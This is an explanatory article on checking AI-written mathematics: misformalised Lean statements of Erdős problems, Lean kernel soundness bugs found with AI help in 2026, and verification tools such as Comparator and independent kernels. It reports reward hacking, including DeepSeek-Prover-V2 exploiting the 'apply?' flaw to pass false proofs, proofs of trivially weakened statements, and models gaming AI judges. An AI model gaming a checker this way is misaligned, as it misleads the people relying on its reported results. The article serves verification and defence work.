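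Programs like these look for known patterns and can't compare a statement with the English original. Language models can, though not yet reliably. In a test on 92 problems whose errors the auditors already knew, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on false alarms but missed slightly more errors. Newer models may do better. Even at these rates, a model is useful for flagging statements a person should read closely, but its approval shouldn't replace a person's reading.

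Careful human review leaves some errors too. Every contribution to the Formal Conjectures repository needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. An audit of 100 of its statements, mostly solved problems and simple tests, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of those were at least as hard as the intended problem, and four were unprovable. Only three were weaker than intended, so proving them might not settle the intended problem.

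Even if only 3% of formal statements are faulty, they can make up most of what an AI proves, because provers solve the easiest statements first and a statement that has lost a condition is often very easy. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open problems have a formal statement that is far too easy, and that an AI proves 80% of those but only 1% of the others. It then proves about 24 faulty statements and 10 faithful ones, so roughly seven in ten of its "solutions" answer the wrong question. These success rates are invented, but a large experiment on open problems produced an even more lopsided result.

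### From 700 open problems to 13 answers

Thomas Bloom's website erdosproblems.com collects more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, so no kernel checked them. It checked its own answers and judged 212 of them potentially correct.

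Mathematicians then graded those answers. Most of the first graders were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they focused on quickly ruling out wrong solutions. Specialists examined the 27 most promising candidates. The team set aside 12 answers as ambiguous, some because the question was too open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
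| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker in place of Aletheia's self-check would have removed the 137 wrong answers but kept the 50 in the middle row, almost four fifths of the 63 correct answers. None of those 50 answered the question Erdős intended, and many were trivial.

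The most common cause was ambiguous terminology. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for several operations. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation, so it often used a valid meaning other than the intended one. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition. Feng and colleagues found that checking the solutions against the intended problems and the existing literature took longer than any other stage. That stage substantially reduced the number of successes, and review by outside experts reduced it again. Several of the final 13 solutions were already in the literature.

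### When the original is at fault: Erdős problems 75, 124 and 728

Problem 728 shows how little it takes to make a hard question trivial. It concerns factorials, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The early Lean version asked whether, for any positive numbers ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both larger than εn,
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and
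- a + b is larger than n + C log n.

If ε is below 1, one can take a = b = n and make n large. The second condition then requires n!·n! to divide itself, and the third requires 2n > n + C log n, which holds for every large enough n. *Formal Conjectures* attributes the fault to the source, which omitted the requirements that ε be small and that a + b stay close to n. The corrected version adds the condition a + b < n + C′ log n, where C′ can be any number above C. For large n, 2n exceeds that limit, so the shortcut no longer works in general.

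The first claimed solution to Erdős Problem #728 came before it was clear what Erdős had meant to ask. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem's wording on the website was still vague when Kevin Barreto announced, on 4 January 2026, that Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, had produced a proof. Further work with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle led to another formal proof on 6 January, after which people following the problem regarded it as fully resolved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as a minor open problem that was solved with known methods.

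Aristotle also proved a version of problem 124, but accounts differ on what was wrong with the statement it proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the weakness until the AI found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof never used. That hypothesis is harmless, because the same proof works without it. The two accounts may describe separate flaws, one in the Lean code and one in the question it formalizes. Feng and colleagues also describe the formulation as flawed and the solution as a trivial reduction to known results, which supports the idea that the question itself was flawed. If both flaws exist, deleting the extra hypothesis would fix the code, but the question would still be weaker than the one Erdős intended.

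The statement of problem 75 had a flaw that no trivial proof exposed. The problem concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points match. Erdős asked whether this number can be ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in a graph whose large finite parts all contain many points with no lines between them. Aletheia gave a correct answer based on a substantial theorem from 2020. Outside experts then pointed out that this was not the problem Erdős had intended. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but the wording in that paper was flawed. Erdős had stated the question correctly in two other papers.

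Another of DeepMind's models answered a stronger version of the question by building a graph with more than ℵ₁ points. Feng and colleagues identify the missing condition, that the graph itself must have only ℵ₁ points. Finding the flaw required knowing the problem's history, because comparing the solution with the website, or even with the paper the website cited, would have revealed nothing wrong.

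### Partial readings in a search over 353 formal statements

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) avoided wrong proofs by working in Lean from the start. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, has a language model write proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. They ran it on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems then available in the Formal Conjectures repository, and it proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. After each proof, experts on the team checked that the formal statement matched the original conjecture.

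That last step was necessary even though the kernel had accepted every proof. Problem 125 and the first part of problem 741 both mention the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians measure this share among the numbers up to N and let N grow, but the share may never settle. If it keeps swinging between 10% and 30%, the set has a lower density of 10%, an upper density of 30% and no natural density. The system first found proofs that used natural density. After the original wording was changed to "lower density" for problem 125 and "upper density" for problem 741, the system solved the corrected versions too.

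The nine Erdős results come from seven numbered problems, two of which contributed two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the main problem listed under their number, and Erdős did not pose one of those two variants. These are real results, and Tsoukalas and colleagues label them clearly, but someone who hears that an AI solved nine Erdős problems may assume that it fully settled nine questions on Bloom's list.

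The team had a similar experience with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system solved it for functions whose values are real numbers. Green then explained that he had meant complex numbers, which include square roots of negative numbers. The system couldn't solve that version directly, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the system proved it was valid. The researchers could correct the reading because they were able to ask Green, which isn't possible with the problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996.

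### Is exploiting a loose statement reward hacking?

When a model derives a contradiction from badly written hypotheses, it passes the check without doing the intended mathematics, which fits the definition of reward hacking. But if the model received only the Lean statement, it did exactly what it was asked to do. Mathematicians also look for trivial solutions and counterexamples to conjectures, and they count finding one as a contribution because it shows that the question needs rewording. For instance, attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that the original needed several extra conditions, which Bloom's site now includes.

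Whether an unintended answer counts as a hack depends partly on what the system knew. Aletheia's 50 unintended answers look mostly like misunderstandings, because it lacked the site's definitions and chose meanings that other mathematicians use. The case for calling a proof a hack is stronger if the model has both the English problem and the Lean version, notices that they differ, and presents a proof of the easier one as a solution to the original. If it reports the mismatch, the same proof becomes a useful bug report. The Formal Conjectures maintainers rely on this when they regularly run DeepMind's prover AlphaProof on their statements, and its proofs and disproofs mostly reveal misformalisations.

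In training, the distinction matters less. Reinforcement learning rewards a proof of a vacuous theorem as much as any other proof, so it can teach a model to look for contradictions in the hypotheses before trying the mathematics. Liu and colleagues note that provers often train on problems that an AI translated into Lean, and that usually only another language model has checked the translations. One such collection has 57,000 statements. Nobody appears to have measured how much current provers have learned to look for these contradictions. For someone judging a claimed discovery, a proof of the wrong statement leaves the original problem open, whether the model cheated or misunderstood.

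### How to check a formal statement

First, a person who knows the subject writes the formal statement or reviews it line by line against the original. If there are several published versions of the problem, the reviewer should compare them, since that could have exposed the flaw in Erdős problem 75. The reviewer can skip the proof because the kernel checks it, but has to review every definition the statement uses, and every definition those rely on, until reaching ones that Mathlib's community has already vetted.

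Definitions need this attention because a familiar name can hide an error. One contributor to the Formal Conjectures repository defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond the highest power are zero, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any theorem about such polynomials would have been vacuous. A vetted definition can also be the wrong one for the problem. In Erdős problem 274, about covering a group with non-overlapping pieces, a contributor used a library concept that combines subgroups differently from taking the union of their elements.

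When Lean's autoImplicit setting is on, Lean may treat a misspelt name as a new variable that can stand for anything, without reporting an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning the setting off.

The agreed statement should then go into a separate file before any system attempts a proof. Otherwise an AI that writes both the statement and the proof can keep adjusting the statement until some proof works. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, calls these "challenge files" and argues that many open problems should have one. A challenge file contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof, and a program can check that a submitted proof matches it. Rute adds that the file may formalise the problem incorrectly, so someone trustworthy still has to write it. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system that turns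 written proofs into Lean, supplies the target theorems in such a file. AlphaProof Nexus marks which parts of the file the AI may edit, and a validator rejects unsafe changes to the theorem.

Fixed statements have already been useful for major results. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomial maps, the repository already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof against that statement confirmed the result. People had written the statement earlier and for other purposes, so nobody could have adapted it to fit the proof. A lesser-known theorem in a new paper rarely has such a statement. Timothy Chow, in the same discussion as Rute, considers that case much harder, because an ordinary referee will struggle to check that the Lean theorem and the written one are the same.

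The next check is to test definitions on cases with known answers. Lean could prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients if the definition were right, so this one-line test would have failed and exposed the mistake. The Formal Conjectures repository contains 2,144 such tests. Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same approach for 492 conjectures about number sequences that an AI had translated into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, their system had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that passed a manual review for correct translation and novelty. These tests work well for definitions but less well for the conjecture itself, because its answer is unknown, although mathematicians may have settled special cases of it.

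The last test before seriously attempting a proof is to look for an easy one. An automatic prover gets a short time to try to prove the statement, disprove it, and derive a contradiction from its hypotheses alone. Trying extreme values by hand, such as zero, one, an empty set or two equal variables, also helps, and would have caught the shortcut in problem 728. If the prover settles a famous open problem within minutes, the statement is most likely faulty. If these tests find nothing, that is only weak evidence that the statement is right, since the misworded problem 75 was hard too.

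Once a proof exists, a reviewer can see which hypotheses it uses and whether it depends on an extreme case that the original author would have excluded. The Formal Conjectures maintainers inspect every proof of an open conjecture by hand for this reason. If they find a flaw, they correct the statement, and the problem stays open until someone proves the new version.

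## Checking that the proof checker was not fooled

Even when the formal statement is right, a report that Lean accepted a proof can be misleading. A program may report success even though the kernel never approved a complete proof, or a kernel bug may let an invalid proof through. In the one well-documented case of a model learning during training to exploit Lean, the flaw was outside the kernel. People found the kernel bugs of 2026 by deliberately looking for them, usually with an AI's help.

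### From source text to accepted theorem

Lean first turns the source text of a proof into a proof term. During this step, called elaboration, it runs the tactics and fills in details that the author left out. The kernel then checks the term. If the term is valid, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use. Finally, Lean reports any errors and saves the result in a compiled file.

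The source text can mislead a reader because Lean lets a file change the language it is written in. Mathematicians use this to define convenient notation, but someone could write a file that redefines the command for stating a theorem, so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem proves something else. The programs that make such changes, called metaprograms, run while Lean processes the file and can also read and write other files on the computer. Kevin Buzzard recounts on Xena that he tested Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

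Lean's kernel is supposed to reject any invalid proof term, even one produced by a metaprogram, so nobody has to trust the elaborator, the part of Lean that produces the terms. After a kernel bug in July 2026, some people proposed restricting metaprograms. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) calls this misguided because an attacker could bypass the elaborator by writing compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory.

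Users do have to trust the kernel and the software it depends on, including a compiler, a runtime that manages memory and a library for very large numbers. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.1 describe a memory flaw that an attacker could exploit to produce a false proof on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same version requires a newer arithmetic library because bugs in older ones could produce wrong results in rare cases.

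A benchmark's reporting stage, where a program decides whether each proof counts, is easy to overlook. A simple program looks for error messages and for the word "sorry" in the text. It relies on Lean's messages rather than on what the kernel approved, and a model can exploit any difference between the two.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the apply? flaw

The drafting tactic "apply?" searches Lean's library and suggests theorems that might help with a proof. If it can't finish the proof, Lean should fill the gap with "sorry" and print a warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in versions before 4.20.0, an unusual type mismatch could suppress the warning. The tactic then reported success even though no theorem had passed the normal kernel check.

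DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model trained partly by reinforcement learning with Lean's verdict as the reward, learned to exploit this flaw. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three of its claimed proofs that relied on the flaw. One was in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and two were in PutnamBench, which uses problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, produced the two PutnamBench proofs.

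The model didn't need to understand Lean's internals for this to happen. A stuck prover may well write "apply?", since people do the same. If some of those attempts happened to trigger the flaw, they received the same reward as real proofs, and training made them more common. This is the most likely explanation, though nobody has published a step-by-step record of how the behavior developed.

In the Countdown-Code experiment, only two of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to cheat. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. But one model that has found the loophole is enough to make a benchmark's scores wrong.

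An audit in August 2026 found more cases. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, compared two ways of using a prover on PutnamBench. In plain sampling, the prover writes complete proofs one after another. In their tree search, a model breaks the problem into subgoals, and the prover makes several attempts guided by each one. The search spends more attempts on subgoals where earlier attempts compiled or that a critic model rated highly. They used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix.

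They then listed the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. Some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's proofs depended on the special axiom behind "sorry", although the code compiled and a search of its text for "sorry" found nothing. The audit removed these proofs from the results:

| Attempts per problem | False proofs from plain sampling | False proofs from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
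| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Eleven false proofs could easily change which model or method scores highest on this benchmark. With 32 attempts per problem, another model in the study, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved only 18 of the 659 problems by plain sampling and 26 by tree search.

The tree search produced more than twice as many false proofs as plain sampling. It rewards whatever compiles, so it may have directed attempts towards branches where the exploit worked. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search method, and their counts can't show whether it was responsible, because the search also gave the prover different prompts, which might themselves have led it to write "apply?" more often.

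### Axiom lists, inert exports and Comparator

The axiom list that caught the false proofs on PutnamBench also shows when a proof relies on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a false proof that the security company built after GPT-5.6 helped it find a bug in Lean's text-handling code. When compiled, one function returned a different result than its logical definition required. From that contradiction, the company could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

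The proof used "native_decide", a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel check it, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which gave the proof's list of axioms four entries instead of the standard three. A reader who knew the standard three would have seen that the proof also depended on Lean's compiler.

An unfamiliar axiom doesn't always mean cheating. Someone might add an important earlier theorem as an axiom because formalising it would take years. Rute (2025) accepts that this could be reasonable, but reckons that each such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

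Axiom lists can also be wrong, because a metaprogram could tamper with the list if Lean prints it in the same session that ran the untrusted code. It is safer to take the proof out of that session first. Lean can export it as plain data, a list of definitions, statements and proof terms with no code that could run when another program reads it.

Comparator, a tool from the Lean developers, builds on this. A person supplies a challenge file containing the agreed statement. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the exported theorem matches the one in the challenge file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then has a kernel check the proof terms. Redefining what "theorem" means in the proof file does not help a bad proof pass, because Comparator compares the resulting terms rather than the source text.

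Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that Comparator would have covered the "apply?" flaw, because the flaw worked at a deeper level than the tactics, but this seems too pessimistic. The proofs in the August audit depended on the "sorry" axiom, which is not on Comparator's list of permitted axioms. If a theorem had never entered Lean's environment, it would be missing from the export, and the comparison with the challenge file should fail.

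Comparator was still immature when the first AI proofs of Erdős problems appeared. In December 2025, Rute thought it was in beta at best. The kernel was another weak point in 2026, because a false proof that exploits a kernel bug can still match the statement and have a clean axiom list.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false, and one such bug is enough to prove any statement. Breitner recalls that people had found very few in Lean over the years. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them in Lean and in other proof assistants. People working with Claude Opus 4.6 also found seven bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant.

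Patrick Hulin found the first of a series of Lean bugs in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on the 22nd. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1 play down the danger, because an exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious metaprogram already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" and instead exploited the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data types defined using other types that contain them, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. In some of these definitions, the kernel dropped a part before checking its type, so a proof could hide an invalid term there and use it to derive a contradiction.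 On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2, the exploit worked even against someone using Comparator.

Kumar's file also passed a second checker, nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Nanoda did not have the Collatz bug, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

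OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then used AI models to search the kernel for flaws and reported what they found to the Lean developers. The table lists the main exploitable flaws from July and August. Lean4lean, in the last column, is a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

| Fixed in | Flaw | Found by | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | A missing check on one kind of definition | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
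| 4.32.2, 28 July | Part of a definition escaped type-checking | Kumar, with AI help | Current nanoda unaffected, lean4lean had the same bug |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Some types that could be propositions went unrecognised | OpenAI | Nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | OpenAI | Nanoda caught both exploits |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Some malformed terms escaped a test for propositions | OpenAI | Nanoda accepted the false proof, lean4lean probably would not |
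| 4.33.1, 21 August | An overflowing counter corrupted memory | OpenAI | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime unaffected |

The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 identify which flaws affected Comparator's users. Two of them, the Collatz bug and the one in the table's third row, affected users unless Comparator also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Several others had no effect because the exploit was lost when Lean exported the proof. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, contains the fixes for all these flaws and adds extra checks. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new data type, which it used to accept unchecked.

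### Why training found one flaw and not the others

The people behind these kernel exploits were trying to find or demonstrate a weakness. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a rival proof checker with its own correctness proof, and used the Collatz disproof to promote his company. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0 attribute the three flaws dated 21 August in the table to OpenAI's adversarial testing. These cases show that models can break a proof checker when asked, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would do so on its own.

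Training found the "apply?" flaw first because a prover can trigger it accidentally by writing an ordinary tactic. Reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it at least once. Nobody is likely to write the Collatz exploit by accident, because it requires a metaprogram that passes a malformed definition directly to the kernel. The flaws fixed in 4.34.0 also required specially constructed input.

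A model that can plan an attack may not need to stumble on a bug by accident, and one that is stuck on a hard theorem has a reason to attack the checker. Yet by 3 December 2026 Breitner had seen no AI agent attack Lean unasked, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. His observation fits the kernel bugs well but doesn't quite cover DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which exploited a bug in Lean without being asked, although it was writing proofs rather than acting as an agent that searches for weaknesses.

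Companies that train provers should use the strict checks when computing the reward, not only in the final test, because a model that is never rewarded for a false proof is less likely to learn to write one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean, axiom lists and the strictest available verification during training.

### When a second checker helps

A talk by Lean (2026) lists nanoda, lean4lean and other independent kernels and argues that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written just after the Collatz affair, disputes that this works in practice. He compares it to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness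 error that the main kernel had passed.

Paulson also criticizes storing proof terms for later checking. He points out that they take up a great deal of memory, and that systems that store them tend to put more into the kernel, where a mistake does the most damage. Isabelle belongs to a tradition that doesn't need stored proofs, because the only way to create a theorem is to call one of the kernel's rules of inference.

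Paulson's point about the track record was soon out of date. Two days after his essay, de Moura's postmortem reported that nanoda caught all the additional bugs that Selsam had found by then. Those cases show that a second kernel can reject what the first accepts, but OpenAI's testers built them on purpose, so they aren't examples of a checker catching a false theorem in ordinary use. Stored proofs also help when the sender is untrusted, because the recipient can check them on a machine where the sender's code has never run.

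A second checker helps only if it fails on different proofs from the first. Lean4lean did not protect against the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's handling of inductive types, including the bug.

Running a proof through several checkers gives less protection if they share code, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of three checkers has a one-in-ten chance of containing a bug that a capable AI could find. If the bugs are independent, the chance that all three checkers contain one is one in a thousand. If two of the checkers share their code, so that a bug in one is always in the other, the chance rises to one in a hundred. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the size of the increase depends on it.

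The number of available checkers can therefore be misleading. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject. According to the Arena's *sonanoda* entry, that checker rejected all 49 bad proofs, but it is an experimental variant of nanoda, so running both gives less assurance than running two unrelated checkers. The bad proofs also test mostly for known mistakes.

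Running several checkers gives limited protection against a deliberate attack, even if their bugs are unrelated. An honest mistake would be accepted only if it happened to hit a bug in every checker. But an attacker who knows the checkers can look for one bug in each and combine them in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did. Each extra checker still makes the attack harder, especially if its developers keep it up to date. The Lean developers responded by having Comparator's public website run nanoda by default and updating nanoda there every day.

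### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Another approach is to prove that a checker can't accept a false proof. Breitner, who works on Lean's development team, first tried something weaker in the summer of 2026. His checker was meant to justify each step in set theory as it ran, so that every accepted proof came with its own guarantee. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow, so he gave it up.

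His next checker, con-leche, needs only a single justification for the whole program. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains objects that make all of them true. No objects can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm and addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using roughly 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

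The guarantee depends on set theory being consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. It also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked the correctness proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a mistake in the proof. An AI wrote that proof, so anyone relying on con-leche should ask the same questions about the proof as about any other AI-generated one.

The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime that execute it. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a Rust version called con-ron, then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a flaw, so a false proof would have trouble passing both checkers. Carneiro has been working for several years on a correctness proof for lean4lean. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI had completed the theory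 behind it, but nobody had published the result.

Since version 4.35, Lean has included the command "lake check", which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. A stricter setting adds the external checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. De Moura warns that the external checkers can't handle the largest new projects. One recent proof in information theory has more than 50 million lines, compared with 2.5 million in Mathlib.

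### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard published a checklist on Xena for claims that a proof "is checked in Lean". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises its four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the stated theorem?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

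Checking for misformalisation, the first question, can take a lot of reading when the mathematics is advanced. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable because a mistake in one of the definitions would probably make the classification false, but the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier.

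The reader also has to compare the formal statement with the paper's headline claim. One of OpenAI's October papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, is a corollary from the paper and not the conjecture itself.

Compiling the code can require unusual hardware. Buzzard's computer quickly ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. A reader without such a machine has to rely on someone who has one, preferably someone independent of the company that made the claim.

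To answer the third question, the reader can use Comparator, which compares the theorem in the code with a separate file that contains only the agreed statement. Con-leche can make the same comparison with its own code, which protects against a mistake in Comparator. To answer the fourth, the reader needs an inert export and current versions of several checkers that share as little code as possible. The Lean and Mathlib communities completed all four steps for the Riemann proof within a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the individual results.

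When Buzzard wrote, nobody had gone through the whole list for many of OpenAI's papers. He had no reason to believe any of them would fail, but until somebody does the work, "checked in Lean" means less for those papers than for the Riemann proof.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two people who work with proof assistants bet $256 on whether a false AI proof would get past the experts. A formal-methods researcher with a background in security bet that it would, and his opponent writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean. For the researcher to win, someone must, within a year, publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and attracts discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, for instance because it claims a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on the proof and take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.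 The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

The researcher argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can check the results, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He points out that the public can't tell whether OpenAI was looking for all the Lean bugs it found or noticed some of them when a model cheated in training. He adds that attackers have repeatedly broken secure systems in ways the designers hadn't considered, including by exploiting the physics of memory chips. A model can also hide a small exploit in millions of lines of code that no person will read.

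The Lean programmer agrees with much of this. He expects more kernel bugs and expects models to exploit them, but he is betting that people would notice quickly. To go unnoticed, an exploit has to look normal to every tool that examines it, which is hard to achieve. For example, when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean's elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel. A short program could run the same test on every definition in a large proof. Code that interferes with Lean's internals also has to call a limited set of distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. If these checks fail, experts can use the inert export to take the proof apart without running any of the attacker's code.

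The Collatz disproof partly supports each of them. The bug report came three days after the disproof was published, which is longer than the bet requires, although experts may not have looked at it for part of that time. But reviewers who examined the file could see that the proof was a cheat, and so could Claude.

The researcher's best chance may be a faulty statement. Comparator accepts a misformalised theorem if the challenge file contains the same mistake, and the proof would also pass the tests for hidden exploits because it would be valid. Specialists took the misworded version of Erdős problem 75 seriously enough to evaluate a long argument for it. The Lean programmer concedes that he gave little attention to this kind of error in his analysis.

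The bet runs until September 2027. Breitner said on 3 December that he had seen no agent attack Lean unasked, which is the closest thing to news about the bet so far. This slightly favours the Lean programmer, but it concerns only exploits, and a subtly wrong statement would also decide the bet.

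## Judging proofs written in ordinary language

Most AI-written mathematics never reaches a proof checker. OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. The rest depend at least partly on prose proofs, which someone has to read. Within days, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs in addition to the three it withdrew. Leech and colleagues call repairs normal for research mathematics.

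Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* why formal proofs can't simply replace proofs written in ordinary language. The theorem must be one that can be stated using the definitions in Lean's library or a few short additions. The argument may also use standard results that the library lacks, and recreating those in Lean can take more work than the argument itself. Having a program check a finished object, as in the AlphaEvolve work, isn't a general substitute either, because the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement.

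### What AI judges do

Expert readers are scarce, so developers have AI judges do much of the reading. A judge can filter a large batch of answers before people see them. Aletheia's self-check did this for answers to Erdős problems, but it let through 137 wrong ones. Judges can also supply the reward in training when no program can score the work, and some benchmarks use them for the final grade. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, uses several judges and warns that they may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how many wrong answers they accept.

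A model that is good at finding proofs may be bad at finding errors. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 250 pairs of Lean proofs. One proof in each pair was valid and the other had a flaw, such as a swapped hypothesis or a bad step with comments defending it. A judge got credit only if it chose the valid proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%. The specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4%, which suggests that it often chose by position. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge much better.

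### Higher scores without better answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measures how training against an AI judge affects accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with known answers. Two small Qwen2.5 models wrote solutions, and a judge that could not see the correct answer scored each solution by how likely its final answer was to be right. Wang compared the judge's verdicts with the real answers on 200 problems held out of training. The table shows five of the 12 combinations of model and judge, before and after 150 training steps.

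| Model being trained | Qwen2.5 judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

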